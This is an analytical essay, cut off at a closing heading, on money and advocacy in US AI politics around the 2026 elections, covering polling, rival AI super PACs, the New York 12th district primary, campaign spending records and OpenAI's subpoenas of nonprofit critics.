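Blue Rose, a polling firm that works with Democrats, also surveyed 6,594 people on 11 March about what the government should put first. 58% chose help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if this limited companies' profits, while 20% chose incentives for American companies to outcompete the rest of the world. But Blue Rose added to the second option that companies might "profit while eliminating jobs in the US," which few people would want to endorse. An industry pollster could get a very different answer by mentioning China in one option and bureaucracy in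 the other. Blue Rose doesn't name a client for the survey in its presentation.

Support for AI regulation also seems stronger than interest in it. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance in Blue Rose's data, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) notes from earlier research that support grows when people hear about specific risks and depends on how the regulation is presented. Pfau and his coauthors thought front groups worked largely because most people pay little attention to policy. If that is right, opinions on AI rules may be fairly easy to move in either direction.

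Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Opposing superintelligence is a much stronger position than supporting safety frameworks or audits, and someone could hold it without having any view on the bills before Congress.

### Candidates backed by AI money

The most useful poll on AI money is one that Politico published in May 2026. *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas* (Doherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Public First, an independent firm with no connection to the political network of the same name, conducted the poll in April.

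In the poll, people chose between hypothetical candidates with different backers. They were much less likely to pick a candidate whose backers wanted looser AI rules than one whose backers wanted stricter rules for AI and technology companies. Politico's article doesn't include the exact wording or the percentages. Respondents were also told what each group wanted, so those who favor strict rules had good reason to choose the candidate whose backers agreed with them, regardless of who was paying. The answers may reflect opinions about regulation more than opinions about AI money.

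Actual voters rarely get such clear information. Only 9% of poll respondents had heard of Leading the Future, compared with 48% for the National Rifle Association. When asked which interests were spending most on the midterms, respondents most often named oil and gas (29%). Leading the Future's affiliates also run advertisements that don't mention AI. Jim Renacci, a former Republican congressman from Ohio, told Politico that until voters realize where money comes from, "a lot of people don't judge it."

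By October, AI money had become a campaign issue. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported a poll in which voters in key states viewed AI money more negatively than money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. Common Dreams is a progressive outlet, and a poll like this is also a warning to candidates not to accept the money. The poll may predict how well an attack on a candidate's AI donors would work, but it can't show how many voters will hear it.

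### How much applies to AI campaigns

A single message probably has less effect in ordinary life than in these experiments. Participants read or watch something because a researcher asks them to, and usually answer questions right afterward. Pfau and his coauthors acknowledge that their students paid more attention than people normally would, and that students' political opinions are less stable than other adults'. Most of the topics were unfamiliar, and nobody was campaigning on the other side, whereas AI politics has two well-funded networks eager to answer each other.

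On the other hand, a real campaign can repeat its message for months, while an experiment usually delivers it once. Every student in Pfau's experiment read the exposé, but most people who saw the influencer videos paid for by Build American AI will never read the reporting about them. Exposing a sponsor is more likely to affect the few people who follow such stories, including legislators, journalists and potential allies. At least two organizations left OpenAI's child safety coalition after learning who funded it, and their departure may have hurt the campaign more than any change in public opinion.

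Researchers have run good experiments on AI messages, but the well-known ones don't test hidden sponsors. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about AI's immediate harms. This is evidence against the common complaint that warnings about extinction distract the public from present problems. Blue Rose Research has tested more than a thousand political videos and found that populist messages about AI did especially well, but it measured support for Democrats rather than for any AI policy.

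Sponsorship might matter more for AI than for wetlands or litter, because many people already distrust the industry. In a March survey by Blue Rose, 67% distrusted leaders in government and technology who say that AI will not cause widespread job losses. Yet in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, trust in technology firms had no significant relationship with support for regulation, so distrusting a sponsor may not change people's views on regulation.

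A fairly simple direct test would show people the same video about an AI race with China, with a label randomly chosen to name Build American AI, the group's known donors, or nobody. Some participants would also see a reply from the other side, and everyone would answer the same questions again a few weeks later. Reliably detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two labels would require about 1,600 people per label, nearly eight times as many as took part in Pfau's whole study.

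## What AI money did in the 2026 elections

The 2026 election results are weaker evidence about persuasion than the experiments on advertisements, because nobody can rerun an election without the money. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count by Molly White's tracking project reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). More than a third of that money was spent on a single primary in Manhattan.

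### The model from the crypto industry

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method: raise a very large fund, use it to punish candidates who favor rules the industry dislikes, and give money to current or potential allies in both parties. The fund doesn't have to defeat every critic, because if one prominent critic loses after an expensive campaign, others may decide to avoid the subject.

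Fairshake's best-known target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who lost his Senate seat in 2024. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) quotes the group's claim that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points that year, so Brown might well have lost anyway. But the strategy works as long as other politicians believe the money defeated him. That became harder to believe in 2026, when Brown won election to the Senate even though the crypto industry had spent $64 million to stop him.

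Adam Kovacevich, who heads the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that Leading the Future was instead a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. That would make it a textbook countermovement, but the dates only loosely fit his account. Anthropic gave SB 1047 lukewarm support in 2024 and endorsed SB 53 a month after Leading the Future launched.

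### The race for New York's 12th district

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its example. Bores, a former Palantir data scientist, had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for the congressional seat of Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the primary was likely to decide the seat.

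The network had spent $1.1 million against Bores by 19 February 2026, when Public First's Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, responded by spending $450,000 to support him (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026)). By the primary on 23 June, both sides had spent many times as much. Published totals range from $21.3 million to more than $40 million, mainly because they include different groups.

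| Published total | Source | What it appears to cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $21.3 million | Sledge | The two networks only: about $8.1 million against Bores and $13.2 million for him |
| More than $23 million | WYSU | The two networks, and probably a smaller group called Dream NYC |
| $27 million | Rogelberg | All AI-focused super PACs: $8 million against and $19 million for |
| More than $29 million | WYSU | AI and other technology groups |
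| More than $40 million | Sataua | All outside groups, including those with no connection to AI |

The sources give the same figure for spending against Bores, about $8 million, all from Leading the Future, but they differ on which groups count as his supporters. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Jobs and Democracy spent about $13 million and Guardrails Alliance, a late entrant, spent $285,000. You Can Push Back, a super PAC that the crypto investor Chris Larsen started, added $3.3 million. Shortly before the vote, Dream NYC had spent more than $1.7 million. Its largest backers were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee who both work on AI safety. These four groups' spending totals a little over $18 million, and what Dream NYC spent in the final days could account for most of the gap between that total and $19 million.

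Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. In February the race was an industry's attack on one candidate, as journalists often described it, but by June that description was no longer accurate.

Leading the Future's early advertising attacked the RAISE Act as part of a patchwork of state rules. Wieder's *'I got crushed'* describes later advertisements that attacked Bores himself. They pointed out that a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto executive later convicted of fraud, had spent $100,000 on Bores's first Assembly race in 2022. One asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" Although the network favors light rules, it attacked Bores, who wrote a safety law, for being too close to tech billionaires, presumably because it thought Manhattan Democrats wanted AI safety. Public First's side made the opposite case more directly,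 with an advertisement that praised Bores as a computer engineer who saw the dangers of unregulated AI and wrote a law to address them.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won 39% of the vote with the help of $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

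The candidate Leading the Future opposed lost, but the winner, Lasher, had much the same record on AI. The group did not publicly celebrate. Public First did worse by its own standard, since it had spent far more and could not claim to have elected a champion of AI regulation. Lasher had been the favorite, so this was also the most likely result without any AI money.

Some supporters of regulation think the attacks helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. The attacks did make him famous. But allies also spent $19 million on his behalf while he was rising in the polls, so the result doesn't show how much the backlash helped.

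### Advertisements that left out AI

The New York race was unusual because voters heard about AI. By August, the Tech Oversight Project had collected more than 175 advertisements by AI-funded super PACs, and most did not raise AI as an issue, according to Jenkins. Koltai, who analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns, found that both networks adjusted their message to the party they were addressing. Leading the Future paid to promote Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" in Texas and to tell Utah Democrats that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA." In Texas, Public First's super PACs likewise ran advertisements that sounded friendly to Trump for a Republican and critical of him for a Democrat.

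The Gober advertisement came closest to discussing AI when it mentioned investing in Texas technology to "defeat China" (The Texas Tribune (2026)). Public First's side supported Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah by quoting Trump's promise that she "will never let you down."

If that advertisement swayed any voters, it did so through their views of Trump, so the result doesn't show what they thought about AI policy. Both networks seem to have concluded that AI was a poor subject for persuading voters, though for different reasons. The public distrusts the industry, which is awkward for Leading the Future, and few voters rank AI among their main concerns, which limits what Public First can gain by raising it.

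Candidates, however, know who paid for the advertisements, so even one about Trump can make a legislator grateful enough to support the funder's position on AI. The networks may have wanted that gratitude more than a public mandate. In Florida, both networks supported Byron Donalds, a Republican, for governor. Leading the Future pledged $5 million, while Public First ran advertisements citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption, which Leading the Future supports.

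### The general election

The two networks had spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries, but they largely stayed out of the contests that decided control of Congress. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races when Sledge published his analysis five days before the vote. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and still had more than $20 million in the bank, according to Stan's (2026) summary of WIRED's reporting, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

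Campaign finance experts who spoke to Sledge thought the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. That is plausible, but lobbies also have ordinary reasons to favor safe seats. The favored candidate is sure to be in office next year and may remember even a small contribution, and a group that wants allies in both parties has little reason to help decide which one governs. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He had his own reason to distance himself from it, since OpenAI employees had been objecting to Greg Brockman's donations.

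The largest exception to the caution was the Senate race in South Carolina, where a Democrat had not won since 1998. American Mission and a super PAC for data centers, Building the Future, supported the Republican, Darline Graham. Estimates of their spending range from nearly $4.1 million to $4.8 million, including money for her primary runoff. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%.

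The table lists races for which the sources give both AI spending and the outcome. The figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | What the network did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and Building the Future spent up to $4.8 million for Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future spent $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
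| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary | Buckhout lost in November |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future spent $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D), and Public First spent $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First spent $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First spent about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), mainly in his primary | Ricketts won |
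| Colorado 8th | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |

The candidates' parties predicted all of these results except Nebraska's, where the Republican faced an independent. Which network had spent the money was a much weaker predictor. Democrats won control of both chambers and took Senate seats in states as Republican as Kansas and Texas. A third AI group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, supported Republicans for the Senate in Iowa, Kansas, Maine and Michigan, and all four lost.

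Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," but most of the Republicans it backed also lost. Big spenders with no particular interest in AI policy did poorly too. *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the candidate Elon Musk backed in Texas lost, and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races.

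White's most quoted finding is that the crypto and AI industries put $74.7 million behind the losing side in competitive races. About $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio, so this finding is also weaker evidence about AI than it seems.

### Why win rates say so little

Suppose a committee supports ten candidates. Nine hold safe seats and would win without help, and the committee gives each of them $100,000. It spends $5 million on the tenth, who is in a close race and loses. The committee can truthfully advertise a 90% win rate, even though it changed no result and spent 85% of its money on the loser.

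Fairshake's record is similar. Its spokesman told a newsletter that it had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or 92%. White found that the group won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing campaigns. The pattern also holds in the primaries for 88 seats where crypto or AI groups spent money. Their side got what it wanted in 80, but 28% of the money went to losing causes (White, in *Election results*).

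Leading the Future also did well in primaries by choosing favorites. Fox News reported that, after a string of wins, the group was entering three Republican primaries in reliably Republican districts, and that Trump had already endorsed two of its three candidates. One of them, Aaron Flint in Montana, won his primary by 30 points, a margin far too large for the advertising to have been decisive. He then lost the supposedly safe seat in November.

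Counting money instead of races is better, but it still doesn't measure influence. A committee that wins half its close races may have had no effect on any of them. To measure influence, we would have to know how the same candidates would have done without the spending, and research on campaigns suggests that the difference is usually small in general elections. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments and estimated that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero, though most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls or visits rather than television. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, found that television advertising does move votes, and moves more of them in races for lower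 offices than in presidential ones.

Kalla and Broockman also found that persuasion works better in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. So the AI networks probably spent most of their money where it was more likely to change results. Even there, the record was mixed. After the Illinois primaries in March, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI and crypto industries had "spent big and lost often."

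Congressional results also leave out much of the industry's election money. More than $20 million, mostly from Meta and Google, had gone to state races by August, and Meta's super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million on them. A few hundred votes can decide a state legislative primary, and these primaries get little news coverage. If AI money changed any results in 2026, it more likely did so in state races than in the Senate.

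### Data centers on the ballot

Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Party labels and candidates' personalities don't complicate these votes, which makes them better evidence of opinion about the AI industry than any of the congressional races.

However, these votes only show views on data centers. A person can vote against one because of electricity bills, water or noise and have no opinion on whether AI developers should report safety incidents. Measures also tend to reach the ballot in places where opponents have already organized, so 40 of 41 probably overstates opposition nationwide.

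Candidates still saw an opportunity in "tech accountability." The Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements on this theme in 136 races for Congress or governor, with Democratic campaigns using them more than four times as often as Republican ones. Such wide use shows that campaign consultants thought the message worked. The group argues that it does work, because campaigns test their messages carefully. The search terms also included "big tech," "surveillance" and "online safety," and the report describes many advertisements that blamed data centers for the cost of living. Few of these advertisements would help a new member of Congress decide how to vote on audits of frontier models.

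Andrews attacked Graham over data centers, and an advertisement in North Carolina attacked Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support. Nobody can say how many votes these attacks moved, but an industry super PAC has a serious problem if its support hurts its candidates.

### Whether the spending deters legislators

Election returns don't show whether a legislator dropped a bill because of what happened to Bores. White and Kovacevich, who disagree about much else, both think the spending was meant in large part to warn other politicians. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that the super PACs are "sending a signal to other politicians" that those who lead a push for regulation without the industry's input can expect an attack. Leading the Future could therefore have achieved much of its purpose without affecting a single race.

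The AI industry's donors see crypto as their precedent. In July 2025, eight months after Brown's defeat, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, an industry-supported law on digital currencies tied to the dollar. About a hundred House Democrats voted for it. Fear of Fairshake may explain some of those votes, but Republicans had also just won the White House and the Senate, and some Democrats thought a weak law was better than none.

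The visible evidence from AI politics points the other way. Lasher promised to pursue AI regulation on the night he won. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose AI transparency bill the White House had pressed him to drop, campaigned against AI super PAC money and won a state Senate race in June. Legislators also sponsored the three frontier AI bills before Congress. One sponsor, Maloy, had received more than $950,000 in support from Public First's side in her primary. That support could have encouraged her to sponsor the bill, but the group said it chose her because she already worked on the issue.

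Politicians frightened by the spending would have stayed quiet, so these examples of defiance can't show how many others gave up. They do show that the threat falls well short of silencing everyone.

The threat also has practical limits. Leading the Future's remaining $20 million would pay for two more campaigns like the $8 million one against Bores, but there are 535 members of Congress and more than 7,000 state legislators. Legislators it attacks can also now hope for help from Public First, whereas Fairshake faced no rival of comparable size in 2024.

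The lesson for a cautious legislator is also unclear. Lasher co-sponsored the same law, which Leading the Future eventually accepted, and drew no comparable attack. It might be safest to support AI rules without writing them, or to show the industry a draft first, though Bores was attacked even after doing that. If legislators respond this way, the number of AI bills could keep rising while their contents get weaker.

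Researchers could use the 2027 legislative sessions to test whether the attack on Bores deterred other legislators. If those facing competitive primaries introduced fewer or weaker AI bills than before the attack, and their colleagues in safe seats did not, that would be fairly good evidence of deterrence. Researchers could also ask staff members in confidence why particular provisions were dropped.

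## How the movement for regulation changed, and who now pays for it

Organized opposition changes the movements it targets as well as the legislators it tries to frighten, and some of these changes help the movement. The US lesbian and gay movement is a well-documented example. It first faced an organized countermovement in 1977, when the celebrity Anita Bryant founded Save Our Children to repeal an antidiscrimination law in Dade County, Florida. The county's voters repealed the law that year by a wide margin.

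### What opposition did to an earlier movement

In *Working Anita Bryant*, Fetner compared 58 flyers, newsletters and other documents that activists produced in the six years before Bryant's 1977 campaign with 70 from the next five years. Most of the earlier documents about antidiscrimination laws were upbeat. They explained a proposed law, appealed to justice and equality, and blamed no one more specific than landlords or employers. The later ones were angry, named Bryant, and described lesbians and gay men as a minority under threat. Groups in New York made the same change, although Bryant's campaign had no direct effect there and their obstacle was a reluctant city council.

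The change was partly deliberate. In 1977 a national group told other organizations that "Bryant is really the perfect opponent," because her fame guaranteed news coverage and her arguments were easy to answer. Legislators had kept asking activists to prove that discrimination existed, and the activists could now point to her.

Fetner found no such change in documents about police harassment or media portrayals, two issues that Bryant's campaign didn't address. She concludes that a countermovement changes a movement's message only on the issues it contests. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the documents about the police were already angry and divided the world into "us" and "them," so they could hardly have changed in the same way. That leaves only the 12 documents about the media for comparison. The internal memos are better evidence that Bryant caused the change, because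 in them activists wrote down what they were doing and why.

Fetner's later book, *How the Religious Right Shaped Lesbian and Gay Activism*, extends the argument to tactics. She partly credits the religious right's hierarchical structure for the growth of similar national organizations in the lesbian and gay movement. When antigay groups bought full-page newspaper advertisements for conversion therapy in 1998, gay rights groups answered with advertisements of their own. This also shows the main drawback of having an organized opponent, since the movement had to spend money on a subject its opponents had chosen.

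### The founding of Public First

Leading the Future, a new network, gave the movement for AI regulation a comparable opponent in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it would help counter the case for regulation made by well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The movement's best-known actions were then still letters from experts. Two months after the 2023 letter calling for a pause, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Advocacy groups had since learned to lobby and had sponsored bills in California, but they had no large election fund.

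The movement for regulation changed in November 2025, when two former members of Congress, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart, launched Public First. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* describes their super PACs as a counter to those of Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and others. A report on the launch, excerpted by the Institute for Family Studies, similarly lists countering the industry's "$100 million spending blitz" as one aim.

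In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, the blogger danieleth, a supporter, gave three reasons why a smaller fund might be enough. The first money spent in a primary makes a candidate known, and later money buys less. Voters favor regulation, so a politician with large donors on both sides can safely agree with the voters. Politicians had always known that AI companies could spend heavily, but serious money on the other side would surprise them.

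The movement was not outspent in the 2026 congressional elections. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts $44.4 million in election spending that year by super PACs that favor AI safety or oppose the industry on populist grounds, compared with $27.9 million on the industry's side. The count leaves out lobbying, most state races and the nonprofits' own campaigns, so it doesn't show which side had more money overall.

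Public First also copied its opponent's methods, including running advertisements that didn't mention AI. In June 2026, according to Axios, Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards." Carson was responding directly to the threat that Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores had posed to other legislators.

Bores treated Leading the Future much as gay rights groups treated Bryant. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported that becoming Leading the Future's first target boosted his campaign. "I appreciate that they're being so direct," he said. When he lost, he blamed "AI oligarchs," WYSU reported.

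The opposition also drew at least one large donor to the movement for regulation. Anthropic said it made its first gift to Public First Action because "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI regulation and it did not want to "sit on the sidelines." The timing of the gift supports this explanation, though companies can give flattering reasons for their political gifts.

### A wider message and new allies

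Public First's leaders put much less emphasis on extinction than the experts' 2023 statement did. In June 2026, Stewart began an explanation of the group's work with "Protecting children, defending American workers." Polling probably contributed to this shift, but advocates had used both arguments before they faced an organized opponent.

Concern about child safety had already helped defeat the proposed federal ban on state AI laws in July 2025. Parents had also begun suing AI companies over their children's deaths. In one of the best-known cases, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in the same week that Leading the Future launched.

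The case for an alliance with workers goes back at least to 2023, when two MIT physicists published a mathematical argument for it in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023). They argued that artists, actors and writers who were already losing work to AI needed the support of people whom AI would harm later, and that companies gained when the two groups fought each other. Max Tegmark is also president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organized that year's pause letter.

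Their model treats the dispute as a series of battles. A side's strength in each battle is its total strength divided by its number of factions. If the movement has *m* factions, and an opponent *s* times as strong has *n*, the movement wins each battle with probability 1/(1 + *sm*/*n*). The movement loses the whole conflict if its defeats ever exceed its victories by *m*, and wins if its victories exceed its defeats by *n*. Against an opponent twice as strong with ten factions, a united movement has an 80% chance of winning the conflict, a movement with five factions about 33%, and a movement with ten about 0.1%.

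These numbers come from assumptions, not data, and the most doubtful assumption is that all the factions want the same outcome. A screenwriter might be satisfied with a contract that limits the use of AI in scripts, but that contract would do nothing about a model that can attack computer networks. Still, the paper shows that leading figures in the movement wanted this alliance two years before Leading the Future existed. Part of the alliance also predated Leading the Future. In 2024, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, and the California Labor Federation supported the training-data bill.

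Populist politicians and commentators joined the movement more recently. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. By then, anger at AI companies was growing in both parties without much help from the movement.

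The fight over data centers shows how loose the new coalition is. danieleth expected Leading the Future to oppose local opponents of data centers and Public First to stay out of the fight. Local residents did most of the organizing against data centers. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits voters' anger over data centers with helping Democrats in key races. Groups that want audits of frontier models now have many more potential allies, but they don't lead those allies. Legislators could satisfy most of these voters by limiting data centers without regulating frontier models.

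Gage's guide lists AI safety groups, "AI populists" and "MAGA populists" as separate factions, but the labels overlap. For example, the guide places Guardrails Alliance among the AI populists, though some of the group's donors are OpenAI employees concerned about safety.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

The opposition also applied pressure through the courts. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a more conventional for-profit company, and in 2025 OpenAI's lawyers used the case to demand documents from outside groups. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, all critics of the company.

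Some of the groups were very small. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that a process server came to Tyler Johnston's home in Oklahoma on 19 August 2025. Johnston was the only employee of The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. Encode, which sponsored SB 53 in California, had three full-time staff. A sheriff's deputy served its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at dinnertime while legislators were still debating the bill.

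OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the subpoenas in public posts. He said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the lawsuit without fully disclosing its funders, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He said the other groups had campaigned against the restructuring and might also have had Musk's backing. Kwon called the subpoenas routine and said lawyers normally start with broad requests and then narrow them. He also said OpenAI did not oppose SB 53 and had only offered "comments for harmonization with other standards."

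It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask Encode about Musk, who had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 and could conceivably have been funding AI safety groups. But the requests went much further. OpenAI also requested all documents about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI" and the name of every donor to Encode, with amounts and dates. Kwon published the list of requests himself, and the blogger thezvi, a harsh critic of the company, reproduces it in *OpenAI #15*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly received requests about SB 1047 and about a bill that might have stopped OpenAI's restructuring.

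A list of donors could at least show whether Musk was one of them, but a group's work on a state bill has very little to do with that question. The San Francisco Foundation received a subpoena even though it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. In August, a judge who had let OpenAI investigate Musk's attempt to buy the company said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain. Kwon's account of SB 53 depends on a narrow meaning of "oppose," since OpenAI had asked Newsom to exempt companies that had signed certain other agreements from much of the bill.

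The recipients describe financial and other burdens. Free legal help saved Encode thousands of dollars, perhaps tens of thousands. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterward, but every insurer turned him down, at least one because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He also worried about former OpenAI employees who had spoken to him in confidence, since their names were in the documents OpenAI wanted. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the searches alone would be expensive and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay.

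No document shows that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, though the effect on a group with one employee would be much the same whatever the motive. Most of what is known about how the subpoenas affected the groups comes from the groups themselves. The subpoenas don't seem to have stopped their work. Encode refused to hand over its private communications, and Calvin wrote that OpenAI never replied to its objection. He waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to speak publicly, so as not to distract from the bill. When he did, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great."

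Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation pointed out that the subpoenas had also diverted attention from OpenAI's restructuring, which her organization wanted people to discuss.

Other attacks also took up the movement's time. The fictitious reporter who contacted Encode for The Wire by Acutus also wrote to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, about "escalating anti-AI radicalism." PauseAI then used the incident in its campaigning. Its *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* told supporters that the smear campaign appeared to lead to OpenAI, but the public evidence leads only to a vendor that worked for Leading the Future.

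### What would have changed anyway

The table separates what the opposition seems to have added from what was already under way.

| Change | Signs of it before August 2025 | What the opposition added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on elections | In 2022 the crypto executive Sam Bankman-Fried paid for a super PAC that focused on preventing pandemics | Public First, which its founders created as a reply |
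| Emphasis on children | Child safety helped defeat the federal ban on state laws | Probably little |
| Alliance with workers | Park and Tegmark's paper, and union support for California bills in 2024 | Wealthy opponents whom both sides could campaign against |
| Anger at data centers | Local disputes over electricity and water | A super PAC that made data centers an issue in a Senate race |
| Time spent on defense | Congress's first attempt to override state laws | Subpoenas, anonymous attacks and further attempts at preemption |

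Rising public concern would have produced much of this without Leading the Future. In early 2025, most Americans already worried that the government would regulate AI too little. Mythos and the Hugging Face intrusion, both unrelated to super PACs, then gave them new reasons to worry. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't measure how many voters were thinking about frontier models.

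PauseAI cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 74% of the British public said preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman abilities should be a priority. Britain has no equivalent of Leading the Future, so industry opposition can't explain this concern. It best explains the form the American movement took, with its own super PACs, large donors and attacks on the other side's billionaires.

Someone could test this more carefully by repeating Fetner's study with advocacy groups' newsletters. If the opposition changed the movement's message, that message should have shifted most on preemption and campaign money, which the two networks fight over, and much less on subjects such as international agreements.

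### The case that the movement is funded advocacy

Opponents of the movement for regulation reply that it is also funded advocacy. Much of its money comes from people linked to effective altruism, a philosophy and social movement focused on how to do the most good, whose members have long considered advanced AI one of the world's most serious risks. A few of these donors have funded research institutes, advocacy groups and training programs for more than a decade, and several have made money from AI.

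| Source of money | What it supports | Financial ties to AI developers | What the public can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna | Safety research, policy groups and fellowships | Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic | It publishes most of its grants |
| Future of Life Institute, which received about $665 million in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin in 2021 | Open letters, lobbying and grants | Its co-founder Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first major investment round | Tax returns and its own website |
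| Anthropic | Public First Action's education and policy work | It is a developer | Its announcements of the gifts |
| Individual employees of AI companies | Super PACs that favor safeguards | Salaries, and often shares | Names and amounts in election filings |
| Other donors to Public First Action | Its general work, and probably its super PACs | CNBC reports Carson's statement that they include employees of OpenAI, Google and X | Nothing, unless the donors come forward |

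The fellowships trouble critics most. Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Some worked for legislators who were drafting AI policy. A constituent who met one of these fellows would reasonably have assumed that they worked only for the legislator. Many people in the movement for regulation would call it capture if an oil billionaire paid for staff to help write energy law.

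The personal ties are also close. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. Before Anthropic had donated, danieleth expected Public First's donors to include early investors in Anthropic and OpenAI, and perhaps Anthropic itself. Citation Needed's *Public First* describes the network as funded chiefly by Anthropic and notes critics' view that the company is pushing policies that would benefit it. Citation Needed is not aligned with Leading the Future, since its publisher, Molly White, is one of the industry's best-known critics.

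The most prominent accusation came from David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, who wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. In this view, Anthropic frightens the public about AI, supports the groups that repeat the warning, and gets rules that only large developers can afford to follow. The accusation is harder to disprove because Public First Action's other donors are secret and because the movement's side spent so much on the 2026 elections.

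### How the movement replies

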